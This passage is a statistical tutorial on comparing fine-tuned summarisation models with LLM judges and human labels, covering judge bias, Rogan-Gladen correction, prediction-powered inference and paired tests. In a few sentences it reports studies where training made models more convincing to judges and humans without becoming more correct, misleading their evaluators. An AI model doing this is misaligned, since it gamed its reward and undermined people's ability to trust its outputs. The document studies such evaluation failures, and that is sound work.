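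Low word overlap with a human reference can change a judge's choice. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 judgments between human and machine summaries. The judges preferred the machine summary more strongly when it shared fewer words with the human one. If training moves a model's wording away from human references, its ROUGE score will fall and its judge score may rise, even if its summaries are as faithful as before.

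ROUGE can also rise while a judge's marks fall. When Lakara and colleagues applied SFT to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.45, but the judge's mark for coherence fell from 4.30 to 4.02 and its mark for completeness from 3.22 to 3.15. Faithfulness improved at the same stage, so these marks for general quality would have misled a reviewer who cared about faithfulness. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ROUGE and the judge's marks all rose.

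Sometimes the two scores disagree because they measure different things, and neither is wrong. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, scored the written reasoning of DPO-trained models on school mathematics problems. Between the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, the judge score rose from 0.134 to 0.576, while an entailment score stayed at about 0.31. The judge rated coherence and correctness, and the larger model answered 74.0% of the problems correctly, compared with 31.5% for the smaller one. The entailment classifier tested whether the reasoning implied a reference explanation. A model can solve more problems without its reasoning getting any closer to that explanation.

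### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Averages can't show which score is at fault, so the reviewer has to go back to individual answers. Suppose an SFT version and a DPO version answer the same 100 legal questions. For each question, the reviewer records which answer the judge marks higher and which has the higher citation F1:

| | SFT has higher F1 | Equal F1 | DPO has higher F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
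| Judge prefers SFT | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Judge prefers DPO | 6 | 12 | 14 |

In these invented results, SFT beats DPO by 68 to 32 under the judge, but DPO beats SFT by 48 to 20 under the rule. The two methods give opposite winners on 40 questions. On another 32, the rule gives no winner, often because both answers have an F1 of zero.

Someone who can look up the law should then read the answers to all six questions in the smaller conflicting cell and perhaps 20 of the 34 in the larger one, without knowing which model wrote each answer or how it scored. Suppose the SFT model's extra citations don't exist or don't support the text in 13 of those 20 questions, are real and relevant but missing from the official answer in five, and are unclear in two. If the same proportions held across all 34, the judge would be wrong on about 22 questions and the rule on eight or nine. The reader should also check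 a few questions on which the two scores agree, because both can favour the same wrong answer.

The next step is to compare answers of similar length. If SFT wins 68% of all questions with the judge but only 17 of the 30 (57%) where the answers' lengths are within 10% of each other, length may explain part of its lead. Thirty questions are too few to be sure, because the standard error on that 57% is nine points. With several hundred questions, a regression like the one in the citation study can estimate the effects of length and citation count together.

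The rule needs its own test, on answers whose quality the reviewer already knows. For a question whose official answer cites a single article, five short answers would expose most of the problems with citation F1:

| Test answer | Is it good? | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the article and describes it correctly | yes | 1 |
| Does the same but uses the law's short name | yes | 1 if the program links the two names, otherwise 0 |
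| Cites the article but reverses its meaning | no | 1 |
| Adds a second article that is also relevant | yes | 0.67 |
| Gives the right conclusion with no citation | partly | 0 |

A program can recognise a short name if it has a list of equivalents, such as "DORA" for Regulation (EU) 2022/2554. Citation matching cannot catch a reversed meaning, so the claims need a separate check. An overlap measure needs a similar set of test answers, including a correct paraphrase, a long correct answer and a copy of the reference with one number changed. The scores can also disagree because an extractor missed the answer, so the reviewer should rule that out first.

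The judge then needs the evidence it lacked. For legal answers, it needs the text of each cited article and separate questions about whether the article exists, whether it is relevant and whether it supports the sentence. Judges can conflate these questions. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a judge that was asked only about relevance disagreed with a person ten times, each time because it refused credit when the source didn't also support the specific fact. More text doesn't always help, though. Ho and colleagues found that judges of short answers often did best without the passage, since they already had the correct answer to compare with.

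If a judge helped to choose the training data, the reviewer should also rescore the answers with a judge from a different model family that played no part in training. The study of the research agent did this after improving the agent's prompt. On 12 tasks, the gain was 0.069 with the original judges and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain didn't depend on the judges' developer. Twelve tasks are very few, but a gain that disappeared under the second judge would have been a clear warning.

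If these checks show that the plan's primary measure was faulty, the reviewer should correct it and repeat the comparison on new questions, as with any other change to the plan. These are the most common patterns and where to look first:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score rises, citation F1 falls | Invented citations, or real ones missing from the official answer | Look up the citations in a sample of answers |
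| Judge score rises, overlap falls | Paraphrase, longer answers, or a judge's taste for machine-written text | Compare answers of equal length and check their claims against the source |
| Overlap rises, judge score falls | Closer imitation of the reference, or clumsier writing | Read the judge's marks for each quality separately |
| Judge score rises, entailment stays flat | The two scores measure different qualities | Write down what each one compares with what |
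| Only the judge used in training finds a gain | The model has learned that judge's preferences | Rescore with an unrelated judge and have people read a sample |

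## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Reading a sample of answers can show which of two conflicting scores to believe. If the sample is random, a reviewer can also use it to measure how often the judge passes bad answers and fails good ones, then use those rates to correct the judge's score. The answers that people grade for this purpose are called the human-labelled set.

### What a judge's pass rate measures

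Suppose a judge passes each summary it considers faithful. Let $\theta$ be the share of a model's summaries that really are faithful. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of faithful summaries it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of unfaithful summaries it fails. The summaries that pass are the faithful ones it recognises, a share $\theta q_1$ of the total, and the unfaithful ones it misses, a share $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$. The pass rate is therefore

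$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows the direction of the error in raw judge scores. If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, its scores are too high for models whose true rate of good answers is below 75% and too low for models above that rate. The measured gap between a weak checkpoint and a strong one is therefore smaller than the true gap.

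The same equation can be written as $p=J\theta+(1-q_0)$, where

$$J=q_1+q_0-1$$

is Youden's J, the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that can't tell good answers from bad has a J of 0. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, their pass rates differ by $J$ times the true difference. The judge in the last paragraph has a J of 0.6, so a ten-point gap would look like six points, but the better model would still come first. The order can only go wrong, apart from chance, if the error rates differ between the models.

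Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for J. When 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that passes every answer has an accuracy of 90% but a J of 0.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was first a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

### When the judge misses more of one model's errors

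In an invented example, both tuned models summarise the same 1,000 reports. The SFT model's summaries are faithful 80% of the time and the DPO model's 74%. The judge passes 95% of the faithful summaries from each model. It rejects 80% of the SFT model's unfaithful summaries but only half of the DPO model's, perhaps because its fabrications read more smoothly.

The judge passes 703 of DPO's 740 faithful summaries and 130 of its 260 unfaithful ones, for a pass rate of 83.3%. For SFT, it passes 760 faithful summaries and 40 unfaithful ones, for a pass rate of 80.0%. That matches SFT's true rate only because the 40 unfaithful summaries it wrongly passes offset the 40 faithful ones it wrongly fails.

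| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| True share of faithful summaries | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.80 | 0.833 |
| Corrected with SFT's error rates for both | 0.80 | 0.844 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 0.80 | 0.74 |

To save money, a team might label only SFT's summaries and use the resulting error rates for both models. DPO's corrected rate is then $(0.833+0.80-1)/0.75=0.844$, and its false lead grows from 3.3 points to 4.4. Sharing error rates can never put the models back in the right order. The specificity in the numerator cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

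$$\hat\theta_{\text{DPO}}-\hat\theta_{\text{SFT}}=\frac{p_{\text{DPO}}-p_{\text{SFT}}}{J}$$

so the correction only divides the raw gap by J. Pooling labels from the two models fails for the same reason. With equal numbers from each, the pooled specificity is 0.63, and the corrected rates are 0.74 for SFT and 0.80 for DPO, almost exactly the wrong way round. With DPO's own specificity, the calculation is $(0.833+0.50-1)/0.45$, which gives the true 0.74.

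The judge's verdicts are right for 92% of SFT's summaries and 83% of DPO's. The usual check on a judge would give little warning of this, because the overall accuracy is 88%, which many teams would accept.

A judge's specificity can fall as the model it scores is trained. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a panel of three judges accepted 41% of a model's wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards, while the model's true accuracy stayed the same. That training rewarded the model for satisfying the panel, so ordinary DPO may have a smaller effect.

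### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the pass rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge marks a large set of answers, and people label a small random sample that the judge has also marked. The reviewer works out how far the judge overstates the pass rate in the sample and subtracts that amount from its pass rate on the large set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate as

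$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\hat p-(v-h)$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on the large set, $v$ is its pass rate on the labelled sample, and $h$ is the share of that sample that people passed. Suppose people label 200 of DPO's summaries and find 148 faithful, while the judge passes 167. The judge overstates the rate by 19 in 200, or 9.5 points, so the corrected rate is 83.3% minus 9.5 points, or 73.8%.

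A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight that depends on how closely they follow the human labels. If the judge is useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

These are the standard errors, in percentage points, that Chen and colleagues' formulas give for the invented example if people label 200 summaries from each model and only the judge marks another 2,000:

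| Method | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen, own error rates | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| PPI | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 | 2.7 |

For DPO, Rogan-Gladen is much less precise than using the human labels alone, because dividing by a J of 0.45 more than doubles the noise. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Even with PPI++, the six-point difference between the models would have a standard error of about 3.3 points if the errors in their estimates were unrelated, so 200 labels per model might not be enough to show which model is better.

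Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen stays accurate when the labelled set and the full set have different mixes of good and bad answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI becomes biased in that case. Rogan-Gladen therefore suits a team that has deliberately collected extra unfaithful answers, while PPI++ is better for a random sample from each checkpoint.

### A reversal on exam questions

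In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal in real data like the invented one. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key provided the true labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to estimate the corrections and tested them on the rest.

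In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. These are the leads that each method estimated, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
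| Rogan-Gladen, own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, own labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The raw scores seemed to show clearly that the wrong model was ahead, and the shared correction made the mistake about two or three times as large. With separate error rates, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead by nearly ten points, and neither interval contains the true lead of 4.8 points.

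Both judges marked about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers wrong, but less than 3% of Qwen's. Their J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Fiedler attributes the overestimate from PPI++ to the judges' poor quality on Gemma 3. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled third of the questions, so an unlucky draw of those questions could also have contributed.

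The judges did better in mathematics, and the differences in J between the two models weren't statistically significant. The two models' true scores differed by 0.3 points, but the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The lack of a significant difference in error rates therefore doesn't justify using the same error rates for both models. PPI++ estimated the difference in scores to within about a point with both judges.

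A comparison of raw judge scores can also be right by luck. In law, Mistral Large marked 72.3% of Gemma 3's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's as correct, when only 33.4% and 30.8% were. Both rates were about 39 points too high, so the difference between them, 2.5 points, was close to the true difference of 2.6.

Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 come from different model families, so these results show what can go wrong but not how often it happens between stages of one model. An SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it are more alike, so the judge's error rates on them might be closer. But preference tuning changes style, which many judges reward, and this could make the rates differ more.

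### Marks that exaggerate a gap

Judges that give marks can rank models correctly and still mislead about the size of the difference. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, compared a judge with one person on 20 pairs of code samples. In each pair, one sample was raw output from a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into source code, and the other was a version that a language model had tidied up. Their marks for usefulness had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both almost always preferred the tidied version. The average marks out of 5 were:

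| | Raw code | Tidied code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge's gap was 2.8 times as large as the human rater's, mostly because the judge scored the raw code so low. If judges mark down a base model's untidy text as heavily, they will exaggerate the benefit of SFT. The study is too small to establish this. The rater also had no experience of reverse engineering, and gave the same mark only a quarter of the time when four of the pairs were repeated.

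PPI works for numeric marks as well as for passes and fails. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a simulated example in which a judge gives marks out of 25 to two versions of feedback on 60 practice interviews, the original and a plainer, shorter one. The plainer version is truly 1.5 points better, but the judge gives longer feedback higher marks and scores the plainer version 0.08 points lower. After a person labels 15 items from each version, the corrected difference is 1.43 points in favour of the plainer one, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the person is 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a team that checked only agreement would have accepted the wrong result.

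### Comparing models on the same prompts

Some reports are harder to summarise than others. If both models summarise the same reports, this difficulty affects both and largely cancels out of the comparison. Suppose people check the SFT and DPO summaries of 100 reports:

| | DPO faithful | DPO unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT faithful | 66 | 14 |
| SFT unfaithful | 6 | 14 |

The SFT model summarises 80 of the 100 reports faithfully, and the DPO model 72. The standard error of the eight-point difference is 4.4 points. It would be 6.0 points if each model had summarised a different set of 100 reports.

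McNemar's test uses only the 20 reports on which one model is faithful and the other isn't. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these, like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 in either direction:

$$2\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}}\approx 0.12$$

A difference this large would therefore appear about one time in eight by chance. With the same proportions on 300 reports, the split is 42 to 18 and the p-value is about 0.003. For small tests, Arawjo recommends the less strict mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.08 for the 100 reports.

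The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, so DPO could be slightly better or much worse. The p-value of 0.12 therefore doesn't show that the models are equal. If the true gap is eight points and the models differ on a fifth of the reports, a team needs about 240 reports for an 80% chance of a significant result. For a four-point gap, it needs nearly 1,000. The plan for the bus summaries used 400, which would give a standard error of about 2.2 points here, so it makes sense to treat a gap of less than three points as a tie.

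The test needs human labels, because running it on the judge's verdicts only tests whether the judge's pass rates differ. In Fiedler's biology questions, they differed clearly in the wrong direction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 against human labels, usually described as almost perfect agreement, still produced false alarms about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo's software combines human labels with a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts by replacing McNemar's test with a paired t-test that includes the PPI correction.

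### Collecting the labels

People should label every checkpoint's answers for a random sample of the test reports, so that each model gets its own correction and the comparison stays paired. Anyone who adjusts the prompt to improve the judge's agreement with people should use other reports, because reusing the labelled ones will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per model and gives no corrected results for fewer than 15. Even 30 is very few, since only about eight of 30 DPO summaries would be unfaithful and available for estimating specificity. If the judge agreed with people on all 30, PPI would make no correction, although the judge's true error rate could be as high as 10%.

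Labelling only the answers on which two judges disagree distorts the estimate of how often a judge agrees with a human. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, one of the researchers labelled all 252 responses on which two judges had disagreed and another 252 on which they had agreed. The analysis then weighted the two groups by how common they were. The main judge agreed with the researcher 91.4% of the time after weighting. Without weighting, the disputed cases would have counted for half the result instead of 8%, and the figure would have been about 77%.

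The researcher in that study couldn't see either judge's verdict or which model had written a response. For summaries, this means shuffling the checkpoints' outputs together and removing file and model names. Layout can still reveal the model, so a script should remove bold marks and headings if the labellers are checking faithfulness. They also need the source report, and will do better if they check each claim in the summary against it.

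Human labels also contain mistakes, and these may depend on the training stage. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people judged a model's answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of preference tuning. On a question-answering task, people became more likely to accept wrong answers after this training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when training used a reward model built for that task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% when it used a general one.

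None of the corrections can fix errors in the human labels, because they all treat those labels as the truth. If labellers missed a quarter of DPO's unfaithful summaries and none of SFT's, DPO's apparent faithfulness rate would be $0.74+0.25\times0.26=0.805$, just above SFT's 0.80. It is safer to have two people label each answer separately and a third settle their disagreements, and to report how often the first two agreed. Adding summaries with planted errors would show whether the labellers catch them equally well in each model's style.

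### How many labels a judge can save

The savings depend on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, $m$ the number of labelled answers and $N$ the total number of answers. With PPI++, the labels are worth approximately

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,(1-m/N)}$$

labels without a judge. In the invented example, $\rho^2$ is 0.56 for SFT and 0.28 for DPO. With 200 labels among 2,200 summaries, SFT's labels are worth about 409 and DPO's about 268. The judge helps least with the model on which it makes the most mistakes.

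Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that however many answers the judge marks, people must still label at least a share $1-\rho^2$ of the number they would need without it. For DPO, that share is 72%. With a much better judge, at a $\rho^2$ of 0.7, 65 human labels and 2,000 judge verdicts give the same precision as 200 human labels alone. Labelling more of the kinds of answers that the judge handles badly saved at most 12.9% of the labels in Kim's examples. A simple random draw is easier and keeps the same reports for every model.

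Rogan-Gladen can need more labels than an example from Lee and colleagues suggests. In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of answers, and about 200 labels give an interval narrower than ten points. But the corrected rate is then zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. If the judge passes 70% of answers, their variance formula gives an interval about 16 points wide for the same number of labels, split equally between good and bad answers.

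Sometimes it is better for people to check a model's answers directly than to correct a judge's scores. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's MMLU-Pro answers, which made 56 pairs. They compared the number of labels needed to estimate a judge's error rates with the number needed to measure a model's accuracy directly to the same precision. Using the judge took fewer labels in only six pairs, even though the comparison left out the work of finding enough wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct check.

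In the invented example, Choi and colleagues' formula implies that correcting the judge's scores would need 28% fewer labels than a direct check for SFT, but more than twice as many for DPO. The formula assumes a Rogan-Gladen-style correction, which uses labels only to learn the judge's error rates. PPI++ also uses them as direct evidence about the model, so it is much less likely to do worse than a direct check.

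### Repeated training runs

Everything so far compares two saved checkpoints, which is enough for a team choosing between them. A claim about the training method, such as that DPO makes models less faithful, needs more than one DPO run, because a different random seed or order of examples might change the result.

Suppose a team trains five DPO models from the same SFT checkpoint, and their faithfulness scores differ from the SFT model's by −6, −1, −3, +1 and −4 points. The average difference is −2.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −6.0 to +0.8. If the team had trained only the first model, it would have reported a six-point loss. Testing on more prompts would make the estimate for each run more precise but couldn't show how much the runs differ. If the claim also covers SFT training, the team has to repeat that stage too.

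Repeating an evaluation can change the numbers even without new training. Asjad lost some result files and reran the same model calls on identical inputs. All the main conclusions held, but the smallest effect the study could detect grew 44%, from 0.039 to 0.056. A team that can't repeat the training can at least generate and score the answers again.

### What to claim when the judge is poor

Before looking at the corrected comparison, the reviewer should calculate the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each checkpoint, with intervals. Fiedler uses these values to warn of problems but not to certify the judge, since some estimates failed even when the values looked good. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge below 0.2, where it adds almost nothing to the human labels. In the invented example, the judge's $\rho^2$ is well above 0.4 for SFT but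 between 0.2 and 0.4 for DPO.

If the judge is poor, the team can improve the judge's prompt and test it on new labels, or report the human labels alone. For cases with very few labels, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labels. This adds a small bias but reduces noise, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A team should choose its method in advance. In Fiedler's biology results, someone free to choose afterwards could have reported anything from a 33-point lead for Qwen to a 15-point lead for Gemma 3.

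The team should base its claim on the human labels. If people labelled 100 reports and found the 14-to-6 split, the team can write that SFT was faithful on eight more reports than DPO, and that the difference could be due to chance. It can add that the judge preferred DPO but missed half of DPO's unfaithful summaries. It shouldn't claim that DPO is more faithful or that the two models are equally faithful.
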